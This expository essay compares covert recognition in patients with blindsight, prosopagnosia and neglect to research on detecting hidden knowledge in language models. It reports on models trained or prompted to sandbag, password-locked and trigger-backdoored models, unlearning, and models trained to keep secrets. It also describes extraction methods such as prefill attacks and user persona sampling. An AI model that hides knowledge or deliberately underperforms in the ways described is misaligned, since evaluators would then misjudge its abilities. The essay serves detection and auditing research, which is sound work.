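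The blindsight patients DB and GY do well when they have to guess, but LF stayed at chance even then, so caution does not explain his failure. Skin conductance may be the more sensitive measure, and LF might have shown a small advantage in a much longer forced-choice test.

In *Knowledge without awareness*, Tranel and Damasio showed two patients with prosopagnosia the faces of people they had known and of strangers. Both patients produced frequent, large skin responses to the familiar faces but not to the strangers' faces. The researchers inferred that an early step in recognition still took place without the patients' awareness. In *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988), all four patients responded more often and more strongly to familiar faces.

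These designs support different conclusions. Stronger responses to known faces show that something in the patient distinguishes known people from strangers, but that something could be only a general sense of familiarity. LF's responses depended on which name belonged to the face in front of him, so he must have kept some information about who the person was.

Healthy people can show the same effect. In the 1993 experiment described in *Covert Face Recognition without Prosopagnosia*, researchers set the viewing time for each person so that it was too short to recognise a face. Familiar faces still produced larger skin responses than unfamiliar ones. A skin response without recognition may therefore require only a signal too weak for the person to identify the face.

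### What a double dissociation proves

Tranel, Damasio and Damasio found the reverse pattern in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (1995). They tested four patients with damage on both sides of the brain to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces.

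Together with the results from prosopagnosia, this makes a double dissociation, in which one kind of brain damage impairs recognition but spares the skin response and another kind does the opposite. The second pattern matters because weakening a single signal could explain the first. Suppose a familiar face normally produces a signal of strength 1, a skin response requires a strength of 0.3, and identifying the person requires 0.7. Damage that weakens the signal to 0.5 would abolish identification but leave the skin response.

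Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, damaged the parts of a simple face-recognition neural network that corresponded to visual processing. The network still showed covert recognition on three kinds of task. Covert recognition can therefore survive damage to a single system, without a separate system to produce it.

But a single signal cannot explain the frontal patients. If the signal is strong enough to identify a face, it is also strong enough to produce a skin response, so weakening it could never remove the skin response without also removing identification. The skin response must also depend on something that identification doesn't need.

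This may not amount to a second system for recognising faces. Bauer proposed two routes, one that identifies a person and another that detects a face's emotional significance. Breen, Caine and Coltheart critically reviewed the evidence in *Models of face recognition and delusional misidentification*. According to Ellis and Lewis, they argued that Bauer's second route is better known for guiding actions than for recognising things. Breen and colleagues proposed a single recognition stage, followed by identification and the emotional response in parallel. The double dissociation fits either model, because damage after the split could affect one branch and spare the other.

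The frontal patients may still respond emotionally to familiar faces. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* concludes that the brain processes the emotional value of a stimulus separately from facts about it. Ellis and Lewis compare these patients with people who have Capgras delusion, the belief that impostors have replaced people they know. In one experiment, five healthy people and five psychiatric patients without the delusion had larger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but five psychiatric patients with the delusion did not. The Capgras patients responded normally to a loud tone, so they could still produce skin responses.

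The frontal patients also lack this skin response but do not have the delusion. Ellis and Lewis offer two explanations. Capgras patients may also have a problem with how they explain strange experiences to themselves. Alternatively, the frontal patients may still feel that a face is familiar, but their damage prevents this feeling from affecting their skin. If so, the skin measurement misses a feeling that is still there. A concealed information test could have the same problem, so a flat response does not prove that a suspect knows nothing.

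Different measures of covert knowledge can also give different results. Ellis and Lewis describe a woman with Capgras delusion, BP, whose skin responses did not distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, but who performed normally on two tasks that measure how faces affect other judgments. The prosopagnosic patient FE showed the opposite pattern. In *Covert recognition and the neural system for face processing*, Schweinberger and Burton (2003) argue that the two kinds of measure depend on partly different mechanisms, which is consistent with these results. They also infer from published cases that covert recognition occurs only when a patient can still encode faces to some extent.

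### A recognition test on activations

Dingeto's test, the Probe of Internal Recognition, replaces the examiner's list with a multiple-choice question and the skin response with a score computed from the model's activations. The probe records the activations at the last token of each option, which works best because the model has not processed the whole option until then. In Gemma-2-9b, the main model in the study, activations at the last token identified a concealed answer 85% of the time, compared with 53% for the first token.

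The next step is to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Dingeto takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no instruction to conceal anything. For each question, the average activations for the wrong options are subtracted from those for the correct option, and the differences are then averaged:

*w* = average of [*x*(correct option) − average *x*(wrong options)].

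Here *x* stands for the activations at the end of an option and *w* for the resulting direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the correct option in one question has activations (3, 1) and the wrong options average (1, 1). In another question, the correct option has (2, 4) and the wrong ones average (1, 4). The differences are (2, 0) and (1, 0), so *w* is their average, (1.5, 0). The second number, which might reflect the topic of the question, cancels out because all the options share it.

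For a new question, each option *j* receives a score

*r*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ · *w*,

and the probe takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises. If four options have activations (0.5, 3), (2, 3.2), (0.8, 2.9) and (0.4, 3.1), their scores are 0.75, 3, 1.2 and 0.6. The model recognises the second option, whichever one it chooses in its answer.

The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the layer. In the early layers of Gemma-2-9b, the probe did little better on concealed answers than on questions the model did not know. Its accuracy rose to 85% at layer 24 of 43 and fell back toward the starting level near the output. Dingeto chose the layer by cross-validation, fitting the direction on some questions and testing it on others. If the same questions were used for both, a direction could score well because it had picked up their accidental features.

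How researchers prepare the activations can matter as much as which layer they choose. In some models, a few activations are so large that they dominate the score. Putting all activations on a common scale raised the probe's accuracy on Gemma-3 from 39% to 74%. Like a patient's flat skin response, a low score may therefore reflect a problem with the measurement rather than a lack of knowledge.

The method needs little training data. Training on ten known questions gave 82% accuracy on Gemma-2-9b, and using 160 hardly improved it. A direction fitted on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity was also about 82% accurate on a general knowledge test, so the probe seems to detect something common to correct answers in many subjects.

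### Detecting that an answer is concealed

An examiner who does not know the correct answer can compare the highest score with the score of the option that the model chose:

*D* = highest *r* − *r* of the chosen option.

In the example, *D* is 0 if the model chooses the second option and 2.4 if it chooses the fourth. If the model cannot answer a question, all the scores should be similar, so *D* should be small whichever option it picks. A large *D* is a warning sign, called a divergence flag, that the model recognises one answer and gives another. For this purpose, Dingeto fits the direction on a version of the same model from before it was trained to conceal or forget answers.

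To test the flag, Dingeto needed to identify which wrong answers concealed knowledge. A question counted as known only if the earlier version of the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the answer options. With four options, independent guesses would pass this test one time in 256. If the later version answered a known question wrongly, that answer counted as concealing knowledge.

On a Gemma-2-9b model trained to underperform, the flag was higher for a random concealed question than for a random unknown one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors that used only the model's outputs did somewhat worse. Under the assumptions of the two-interval formula for blindsight, 72% corresponds to a sensitivity *d′* of about 0.8, which is weak evidence about a single answer. If the questions were independent, however, averaging the flag over 25 of them would give five times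 the sensitivity, so the method may be more useful for judging a whole test than a single answer.

The flag does not show why the model recognises one answer and gives another. It would probably also appear for the base models that made errors with negation in Laubrock's experiment. The probe, like the skin test, detects recognition, although Dingeto's title refers to a lie detector. An examiner also needs evidence about how the model behaves under other conditions before calling a wrong answer concealment.

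### Concealed and erased knowledge

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers they knew were wrong. A probe identified the concealed correct answer in 70% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it identified the correct answer in 28% to 40% of cases, close to the 25% expected from chance.

The other tests used models whose weights had been changed. One model answered correctly only when the prompt contained a trigger, and another had learned to imitate a weaker model. Dingeto also tested two models from an outside group, one that showed its abilities only when given a password and one that had undergone circuit-breaking, which is training meant to disrupt a model's internal processing before it can produce unwanted output.

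Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. Dingeto tested two methods. Representation misdirection, or RMU, changes a model's activations on the unwanted subject. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, trains it to avoid the unwanted answers. The table gives the share of correct answers that the probe identified.

| Model and treatment | Correct answer identified | On unknown questions |
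|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained to fail without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma, trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
| Gemma, password-locked | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma, circuit-broken | 90% | about 30% |
| Gemma, RMU | 39% (85% before) | 35% |
| Qwen, biology, RMU | 36% (85% before) | 35% |
| Qwen, biology, NPO | 38% (85% before) | 35% |

Dingeto gives a range of 85% to 93% for trained concealment, but this leaves out the 63% for the model trained to imitate a weaker one. Imitation may be the kind of concealment most relevant to sandbagging, since plausible mistakes are a good way for a model to look weak. The probe still identified this model's hidden answers almost twice as often as answers the model did not know.

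Dingeto distinguishes concealment from erasure with a behavioural test. Knowledge counts as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none of these works. The test classifies models without using the probe's results, which avoids circular reasoning. "Erased" is a fairly weak claim under this definition, since further training can bring some of the knowledge back.

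The probe's results are especially hard to interpret for RMU, which deliberately alters the kind of activations that the probe reads. The probe might fail because RMU has scrambled these activations, even though much of the information survives in the weights. Scrambling is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the result was similar for Qwen after NPO, which does not target activations directly. But on another model, Zephyr, the probe still identified 51% of the correct answers after NPO, down from 91%. Dingeto adds that these Qwen and Zephyr models had lost more knowledge than intended.

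A more selective test was meant to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma. The probe's accuracy on cybersecurity fell to 34%, below the 42% it reached on questions whose answers the model had never known. The damage was greatest in cybersecurity, but accuracy also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

### Steering, open questions and limits

To test whether Gemma uses the direction, Dingeto added it to the activations at a wrong option in questions that Gemma knew. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. The right baseline is this 0.5%, rather than the 25% expected from random guessing, because Gemma normally answers these questions correctly.

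When Dingeto added a direction for the letter itself at the same place, the model never chose the option, so the steered direction does more than make the model likelier to write a particular letter. Steering also worked on another model, Phi-4, but less often, at 12.2%. The direction can therefore influence an answer, but most steered answers did not change, and removing the direction did not show that the model needs it.

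The test requires a set of possible answers, so Dingeto also tried a version for open questions. This version collects answers from the model under normal conditions and under conditions designed to draw out its knowledge, then uses them as the options. On general knowledge questions for which an honest model had produced right and wrong answers, the probe identified the right one 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance. For a model trained to conceal, the figure was 74%, but a comparison that used only the text of the answers reached 68%, so most of the probe's success there may come from the wording of the answers.

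The divergence flag does not work well for open questions, because the collected answers nearly always include one that the model recognises. Dingeto instead measures how strongly the model recognises its best candidate. This score was higher for a random concealed question than for a random unknown one 78% of the time. The result comes from one model and only factual questions. The method would not suit a long piece of reasoning, because nobody can list the possible answers.

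The main test has other limits. The flag requires access to an earlier version of the model, which a developer has but an outside examiner may not. The probe cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. Dingeto trained several of the test models only once, so the results might differ in another training run. A model can be trained to defeat the readout, so a low score is not reassuring unless the examiner knows how the model was trained.

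### Scores that are too low

Symptom validity testing uses only the person's answers. Clinicians use it when they suspect that someone is exaggerating a problem such as memory loss. They might show the person 50 pictures, then present each one next to a new picture and ask which one the person saw before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would have to guess and should get about 25 right.

Someone with no memory of the pictures has a probability of about 0.003 of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing. A person who scores this low probably recognised many of the pictures and avoided choosing them, so a score that looks like severe memory loss is evidence of memory, though not conclusive evidence.

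For a test with *m* options, suppose that a person knows a share *k* of the answers, avoids the correct option on all of those, and guesses on the rest. The expected score is

(1 − *k*)/*m*.

In the picture test, someone who knows 40% of the answers and avoids all of them would score 30% on average, or 15 out of 50. But few people who fake a memory problem avoid every answer they know. Someone who knows all 50 answers but deliberately gives the right one 40% of the time would score 15 or lower in only about one test in ten. If they gave the right answer 60% of the time, they would score above chance and almost never be caught.

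*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a score below chance as a marker with high specificity and low sensitivity. Honest people rarely score below chance, but most people who fake symptoms don't either, so clinicians combine several tests.

A low score also doesn't always show an intention to hide something. The blindsight patient GY scored below chance when he had to choose the quadrant where a patch had *not* appeared, although he was trying to follow the instruction. Whether a low score is evidence of deliberate avoidance depends on what the subject thinks the task is.

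### Models told to underperform

Cacioli gave three small language models 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Every question had ten options, so guessing would give a score of 10%. The models answered once under normal instructions and once after being told to underperform, as if they were much weaker. The score did not fall significantly below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The lowest was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B in law.

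Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama followed it, and its score in economics fell from 49.2% to 30%, but it did this largely by favoring two answer positions rather than by avoiding correct answers. It chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26% of the time, whereas even use of the ten options would give 10% each. In physics questions where E was correct, Llama's accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to do badly.

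When Cacioli gave the models a clearer task, choosing the option they thought least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3%. Both had enough knowledge to score below chance, but the instruction to underperform did not lead them to use it to avoid correct answers. Llama stayed above 10% even on the clearer task.

The ten-option format also makes avoidance hard to detect when a model knows little. Llama scored 26.4% in law under normal instructions. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 18%. By the formula above, avoiding the correct answer whenever it knew it would lower its expected score only from the chance level of 10% to 8.2%, a difference too small to detect reliably with 500 questions. With two options, the same avoidance would lower the expected score from 50% to about 41%, which would be easy to detect with 500 questions. This suggests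 that future tests should use fewer options. It does not change Cacioli's main result, because the models' actual scores were all above chance.

### A preference for certain positions

Llama might have chosen E and F because of how the questions were written. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by rotating the options in 2,000 questions so that different text appeared at every letter. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. When told to underperform, it answered 72.1% of the rotated questions correctly when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

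Llama's answers depended partly on the text of the questions. It gave the same letter before and after the rotation for only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence that it was following position. Its overall preference for E, however, hardly changed.

The 4.3% at A also shows how a symptom validity test could give a false alarm. About 200 questions had their correct answer there, and a random guesser would score that low on them less than once in a hundred times. An examiner who had only these questions might conclude that Llama was recognising the right answers and avoiding them, when it just rarely chose A. Spreading the correct answers evenly over the ten positions prevents this. If a model chooses position *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, regardless of the question, its expected score is

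*p*₁/10 + *p*₂/10 + … + *p*₁₀/10 = 1/10,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Its preference for particular letters then cannot push its expected score below chance.

Cacioli proposes using the preference itself as a sign of underperformance. Entropy measures how evenly a model uses the ten letters. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even use and 0 means always choosing the same letter, it is

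−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₀ log *p*₁₀)/log 10.

Llama's entropy fell from 0.97 under normal instructions to 0.68 when it was told to underperform. An examiner can calculate entropy without the model's activations or the correct answers. But so far the evidence comes mostly from closely related models, and Cacioli does not know how often other unusual prompts would produce the same pattern in a model that was not underperforming.

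A more detailed instruction can make the problem worse. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two Llama models with six instructions to do badly. One told them to find the most likely correct answer and then choose another, which is the strategy that symptom validity testing should detect. Under this instruction, however, Llama-3-8B chose option I 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 87.4% of the time. Both models also always chose I when given the answer format without a question. They apparently fell back on a default instead of identifying the right answer and avoiding it.

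The ordinary instruction to underperform had a less extreme effect. Both models concentrated their answers on one letter, but they were still more likely to answer a question correctly if they had done so under normal instructions. Their answers therefore reflected some knowledge, and an examiner who discarded them because of their low entropy would lose this evidence.

Despite these results, a score below chance is still useful evidence of knowledge, provided that the correct answers are spread evenly and the subject understood the task. An ordinary low score is now much harder to interpret, because a model can underperform without checking which answer is correct. Cacioli suggests that more capable models may work out the correct answers and avoid them, in which case symptom validity testing could work on them, although it failed on these small models.

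A capable model could also avoid detection by getting a believable number of answers right. Cacioli describes an experiment in which one group of researchers trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The models imitated the scores of weaker models well enough to defeat detection methods that relied on accuracy. Such a model would not have to score below chance, and if it also spread its answers over all the letters, measuring the entropy of those answers would not expose it either.

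## Effects on other tasks and on relearning

A subject can avoid the right answer only if it knows what the examiner is looking for. In an indirect test, the examiner sets a different task and checks whether the knowledge affects the result. One such effect is priming, in which an earlier experience changes how someone does a later task even if they do not remember it. Another is savings, in which people learn something faster because they once knew it. Both can appear in people who are doing the task as well as they can.

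### Word stems in amnesia

Graf, Squire and Mandler published a classic demonstration of priming in 1984. Amnesic patients and healthy people read lists of common words and later saw three-letter beginnings, such as CHA for "chair", that also fit many other words. The patients did much worse than the healthy people when asked to use the letters to remember a word from the list, but they produced as many of the listed words when asked to write the first word that came to mind.

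People sometimes write a listed word by coincidence, so researchers subtract a baseline:

priming = share of stems completed with the listed word − share completed with that word by people who have not read it.

If people complete 50% of stems with the listed words after reading the list, and 10% without reading it, the priming effect is 40 percentage points.

The letters and the right answers were the same under both instructions, so the patients' difficulty depended on what they were trying to do. A patient who is trying to remember may think of "chair" and reject it because it doesn't feel like a memory, while someone who only has to write a word has no reason to reject it.

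The test is easier to interpret in amnesic patients than in healthy people, who may notice that their answers come from the list and start recalling it on purpose. But the patients kept less than a memory of the list. Reading "chair" can make the word easier to produce for a while without leaving any record of where or when the person read it. The effect disappeared within about two hours in both groups.

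### The burning house

In 1988, Marshall and Halligan showed a woman with left-sided neglect two drawings of a house that were identical except for flames coming out of the left side of one. She said the houses were the same, yet when asked which she would rather live in, she consistently chose the one that was not on fire. She seemed to have knowledge of the flames that could guide her choice but not her description of the drawings.

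Later patients behaved less consistently. *Break-Down of Perceptual Awareness in Unilateral Neglect* (Bisiach and Rusconi, 1990) described four patients who could not detect differences on the left of paired drawings and whose preferences reflected those differences only some of the time. Tracing the outline with a finger usually did not help them find the difference, even though the finger crossed the altered detail or followed its edge. One patient kept choosing the burning house because it seemed more spacious on the left, where the flames widened its outline. Manning and Kartsounis (1993) described a man who chose the other house and explained that it had an extra fireplace. They suggested that such invented explanations reflect how much of the left side a patient has registered without being fully aware of it.

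In *Different patterns of confabulation in left visuo-spatial neglect*, Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2018) showed the houses 60 times to a man known as PC. He never noticed the flames, but he always said that the houses were different, and he chose the burning one every time. He gave a reason for 50 of these choices, and 37 of the reasons mentioned a pergola, grapes or a little plant. He may have registered a shape on the side of the house and taken it for something growing there. His choices show that the flames affected him, since he would be very unlikely to choose the same house 60 times by guessing, but they don't show that he registered the flames as fire.

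The same patient came closer to the original result with a pair of banknotes, one of which was missing its left part. He called them identical in all five sessions and always chose the complete one. Someone choosing at random would pick the complete one all five times about one time in 32.

Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025), in *Burning houses revisited*, ran a much larger test with 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. They registered the main analysis in advance so that they could not adjust it to fit the results. The patients said which picture they preferred in each pair. In the critical pairs, one picture was intact and the other had either fire or plain shading added to one side. The shading was a control, since someone might avoid the burning house only because the drawing looks lopsided or untidy.

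Only one patient reliably preferred the intact pictures while calling the pairs identical, and that patient did not have neglect. With looser criteria, Moore and colleagues found five more, one of whom showed signs of neglect. All six avoided the shaded pictures about as much as the burning ones, so they probably did not choose based on the meaning of fire. Among 54 patients, one could also easily show such a preference by chance unless the criterion was very strict. The preference that Marshall and Halligan reported therefore seems neither common in neglect nor specific to it.

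Other experiments provide better evidence that neglected objects can influence patients through their meaning. The review *Seeing without a Scene* describes patients who miss a picture on the left when something else competes for their attention. If the unseen picture is of a baseball, they are faster to recognise a baseball bat straight ahead. A ball does not look like a bat, so the patients must have processed something about what the unseen object is. This experiment also avoids a weakness of the house test, in which patients can prefer one drawing for reasons the examiner never considered.

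### Models that use a fact and deny having it

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information in their answers while refusing to reveal it. One of these, the model that denies knowing the user's gender, is a version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024. Its training data included 500 questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a user of one gender. Nothing in the data stated the gender, so the model had to infer it.

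Another version of Gemma plays a guessing game called Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word did not appear in its 300 training conversations. The third model, based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary request with an extra instruction in Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters and digits. The hidden instruction might be to reply in Polish or to use only capitals. The model learned from 43,000 examples to follow the instruction without decoding it for the user.

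All three training sets also contained attempts to extract the secret, which the model learned to resist. To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the information. For instance, they asked the Taboo model to hint at any word and checked whether it chose the secret one. On these tasks, the trained models did about as well as the original models when given the secret in the prompt.

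Training can make such a test too easy. In an early draft of the study, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models only on data related to the secret. This biased the models' activations toward the secret, and methods that read activations worked unrealistically well on the Taboo model. For the final version, the researchers added ten unrelated chat examples for every relevant one.

### Getting the secret out

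Some of the techniques need only the model's text. In a prefill attack, the researchers write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In user persona sampling, they have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Training may have tied secrecy to the role of assistant, so the model may reveal more when it writes as someone else. The researchers also fill prompts with many examples of an assistant giving away secrets, hoping the model will follow the pattern.

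Other techniques use the activations. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next token, to the activations of a middle layer. It shows which words the model would favour if processing stopped there. A similar method looks for the tokens whose own vectors are closest to the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. To find features that might reveal the secret, Cywiński and colleagues gave each feature a score:

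score = average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1/*d*),

where *d* is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens gets nearly seven times the score of an equally strong one that is active on half of them. This favours features that say something specific about the prompt. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the activations, which might disrupt the concealment more than the knowledge.

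To compare the techniques, they gave each one's output to an auditor, a smaller language model used to guess the secret. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the hidden instruction. GPT-4 rated how close each of those five came, and only the best one counted. The baseline was the auditor's success when given only a prompt and the model's response. For the gender model, blind guessing would succeed half the time, so only a score well above 50% is meaningful.

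The results depended on the model's task. When ordinary requests made the model's secret relevant, words or features from its activations helped the auditor in most settings. Words or features from the original model, without the added training, did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was Base64, some of which the original Llama could already decode. Lists of words were generally more useful than written descriptions of features.

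Prefill attacks and user persona sampling worked best when the models were asked directly for the secret, giving the auditor a success rate of over 90% for both the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Reading the activations helped less in these two settings. Added noise had little effect, and prompts full of examples did not get the models to reveal their secrets, perhaps because the models could not take in enough examples at once.

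The Taboo model resisted nearly every elicitation method. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed one English word. Prefill attacks worked noticeably better when they asked for the word in another language, which suggests that the model had learned to block the English word rather than the idea. The activations were also less informative than one might expect. The model can refuse a direct question without representing the word, so the activations at that moment may not contain it. An examiner looking for hidden knowledge inside a model should therefore give it a task that uses the knowledge.

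In both prefilling and the word-stem test, the subject continues a text instead of answering a question about what it knows, and reveals information that it did not give when asked. But the models had learned to refuse, whereas the patients were not hiding anything. A model will also continue almost any opening, and may make up a secret if it has none. The researchers could score the continuations only because they had chosen the secrets.

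These models were also fairly easy targets. Each had learned its secret in a single round of training, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor might have uncovered it by holding a longer conversation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies a more realistic case, Chinese models whose developers had already trained them to censor certain subjects. The researchers tried prefill attacks, steering and further training for honesty. The difficulty with these models is that nobody outside the developer knows exactly what they learned to withhold.

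*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) comes closer to priming. It gave models single words to keep secret, all common nouns or abstract concepts, and studied how the instruction affected their writing. It describes the resulting leakage as involuntary. *Seamless Deception* (2026) looks for signs of concealment in writing unrelated to the secret. It collects short stories from models that are concealing knowledge and from the ordinary models they were based on, then trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier attributes most of a new model's stories to a concealing model, the auditor concludes that the new model is hiding something.

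Such a classifier can indicate that a model may be concealing something, but not what. It might also learn to recognise side effects of the training that created the concealers, in which case it would flag models that had been trained similarly for innocent reasons. The study concludes that larger models conceal knowledge better, so the method may be least effective on the largest models, which matter most.

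### Savings in relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the savings method in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them after a delay. He could measure memory this way even for lists he could no longer recite:

savings = 1 − (trials needed to relearn) / (trials needed the first time).

If a list took 20 trials at first and 12 later, the savings are 40%.

Nobody counted how many trials a patient with prosopagnosia first needed to learn a celebrity's face, so researchers need something else to compare relearning with. De Haan, Young and Newcombe (1987) asked a patient to learn names for faces he did not recognise. He learned a face's true name faster than a name that belonged to someone else. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2024) cites two other groups that found the same effect.

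All the faces seem equally unfamiliar to the patient, so if he learns the true pairs better, this suggests that he has kept some link between the face and the person. But the false names must be plausible, because anyone who can judge age would find it harder to learn an old man's face with a young singer's name. Swapping names only among people of similar age, sex and occupation reduces this problem.

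The same researchers also had the patient classify printed names, for example as belonging to politicians or pop stars, while faces appeared that he was supposed to ignore. His reaction times depended on whose face appeared. The task required no training on the faces, so it measured knowledge he still had rather than knowledge he could relearn.

### A damaged network that passes indirect tests

The neural network of Farah and colleagues shows how a single damaged system could produce such results. It has one group of units for faces, another for names and a third for facts about people, such as their occupation. Two groups of hidden units connect the faces and the names to the facts. Signals travel in both directions, so a face can produce a name and a name can produce a face. The researchers trained the network on a set of invented people, then removed units from the face group or from the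 hidden units next to it. The facts and names stayed intact, as they do in a patient who still knows people by name.

The damaged network often failed to name faces correctly, but when the researchers retrained it, it learned true face-name pairs faster than false ones. It also processed familiar faces faster than new ones, meaning that its activity settled into a stable pattern sooner. Faces also affected how quickly it classified names by occupation. A politician's face sped up its classification of another politician's name and slowed its classification of an actor's.

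These effects are possible because the network stores each person in many connections. Damage destroys some of them, but the rest still push activity toward the right answer. If producing a name requires a link of strength 0.7 and each training trial adds 0.1, a link that damage has weakened to 0.4 produces no name but needs only three more trials, whereas a new link starting from zero needs seven. The weakened link could also speed up or slow down a decision about a printed name, because the decision needs only a small push in one direction.

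Farah and colleagues' model showed that damage to the face system could produce the patients' results. This does not rule out the competing explanation, that the face system is intact but disconnected from awareness. But it removes the main reason to believe it, which was that reacting to a face without recognising it seemed to require an intact system.

### Recognising faces in groups

The two explanations differ more clearly on what should happen when the patient gets extra input. It might push a weakened system past the level it needs to produce a name, but it should make no difference if the connection to awareness has been cut.

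In 1990 Sergent and Poncet gave such help to PV, a patient with severe prosopagnosia. They showed her eight faces at once, and she could not name any of them. They then told her that all eight people had the same profession. She worked out that they were politicians, named seven and gave biographical details about the eighth. These were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. She also named all eight faces in a group of actors, but recognised nobody among the singers or the television personalities. When the researchers showed her the faces one at a time afterwards, she recognised none of them.

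This is called provoked overt recognition, and researchers later found it in at least three other patients. One of these patients could still name the faces individually soon afterwards but recognised none of them two months later.

Pitcher and colleagues asked whether several photos of one person would work as well as several people with one profession. Their patient, a British man they call Herschel, had lost the ability to recognise most faces after two strokes in 2008. Over two sessions five weeks apart, he saw six photos of each of ten famous people, first one at a time and then together, mixed with photos of strangers. Before showing him the group, the researchers replaced any photo he had recognised on its own.

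In the first session he recognised 7 of the 10 famous people from the groups. For three of them, King Charles, Paul McCartney and the politician Priti Patel, he had not recognised any photo on its own. The same thing happened with McCartney in the second session. He never claimed to recognise a stranger, so he was not just becoming more willing to say "yes". When the researchers gave him the names in writing, he knew who all the famous people were.

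Pitcher and colleagues suggest that each photo of a person adds some activation to the same stored representation of their face. One photo might show a typical hairstyle and another a typical expression, and together they activate the representation enough for recognition. A similar process could explain PV's success. Faces that each weakly suggest "politician" would together activate that category, which would in turn add activation to the representations of the individual politicians.

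But Herschel's results can be explained without this kind of pooling. His recognition of single photos was unstable. He recognised five photos of Margaret Thatcher in the first session and only one of the same photos in the second. If he had an independent 10% chance of recognising any photo each time he saw it, he would miss all six photos of a person 53% of the time and then recognise at least one of them in the group 47% of the time. About a quarter of famous faces would therefore show the provoked pattern by chance. The researchers also gave him a hint by telling him that all six photos in a group showed the same person, and they showed the groups for longer than the three seconds allowed for single photos. He usually answered within a few seconds, so the extra time probably mattered little.

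Luck is a much less likely explanation for PV, who had not recognized a face in 15 years and then named seven people from one group. The hint about their profession must have helped, but she could not have used it to tell the politicians apart.

Both patients are hard to explain by an intact system that is completely cut off from awareness. A partial disconnection could still explain them, because a poor connection might carry a strong signal but lose a weak one. In Herschel's case, brain scans favour damage to the face system itself. The areas that normally respond to faces still did so, but more weakly than in healthy people of his age.

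### Relearning after unlearning

Relearning can also be used to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model. If a model answers questions about viruses badly after unlearning but recovers after a little retraining, the knowledge may never have been removed. Alternatively, the retraining may have taught it the answers again.

Deeb and Roger addressed this objection in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set, such as the birthdays of different strangers. For information learned in their original training, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Most earlier work had not tested whether retraining simply supplied the missing facts, but that cannot explain this result. Deeb and Roger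 also found that unlearning can look more thorough than it is when researchers test it on facts recently added to a model.

Che, Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when they undid leading unlearning methods with as few as 16 steps of further training. Training can also bring back abilities that a model has learned to hide. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that a few good examples were often enough to restore a password-locked model's full performance without the password. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes newer work that recovered almost all of the hidden performance with help from only a weaker model, which provided examples and then graded the stronger model's answers during reinforcement learning. The weaker model could not do the tasks as well itself, so most of the recovered ability must have come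 from the stronger model.

Fast relearning shows that something useful remained in the weights. It does not show that the model could have used it before the retraining. Suppose a model answers a question by multiplying the activations that describe it, *x*, by a number *g*, and then applying the weights *W* that store the facts:

answer = *W*(*gx*).

Normally *g* is 1, and the right answer scores 5 while the others score 0. If unlearning sets *g* to 0, every answer scores 0, however the examiner words the question. A probe on the activations after this step would also find nothing. But *W* is unchanged, so if retraining on ten facts raised *g* to 0.8, the right answer would score 4 on every question, including those about facts not in the retraining data.

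Real unlearning is messier than this, but the example passes Deeb and Roger's test even though the model had no usable knowledge before retraining. Until then, the stored facts affected neither its answers nor the activations that lead to them, so they were not covert knowledge in the sense used here. A password-locked model recovers just as quickly, although the right prompt could have brought out its abilities all along, so the two models cannot be distinguished by how fast they relearn.

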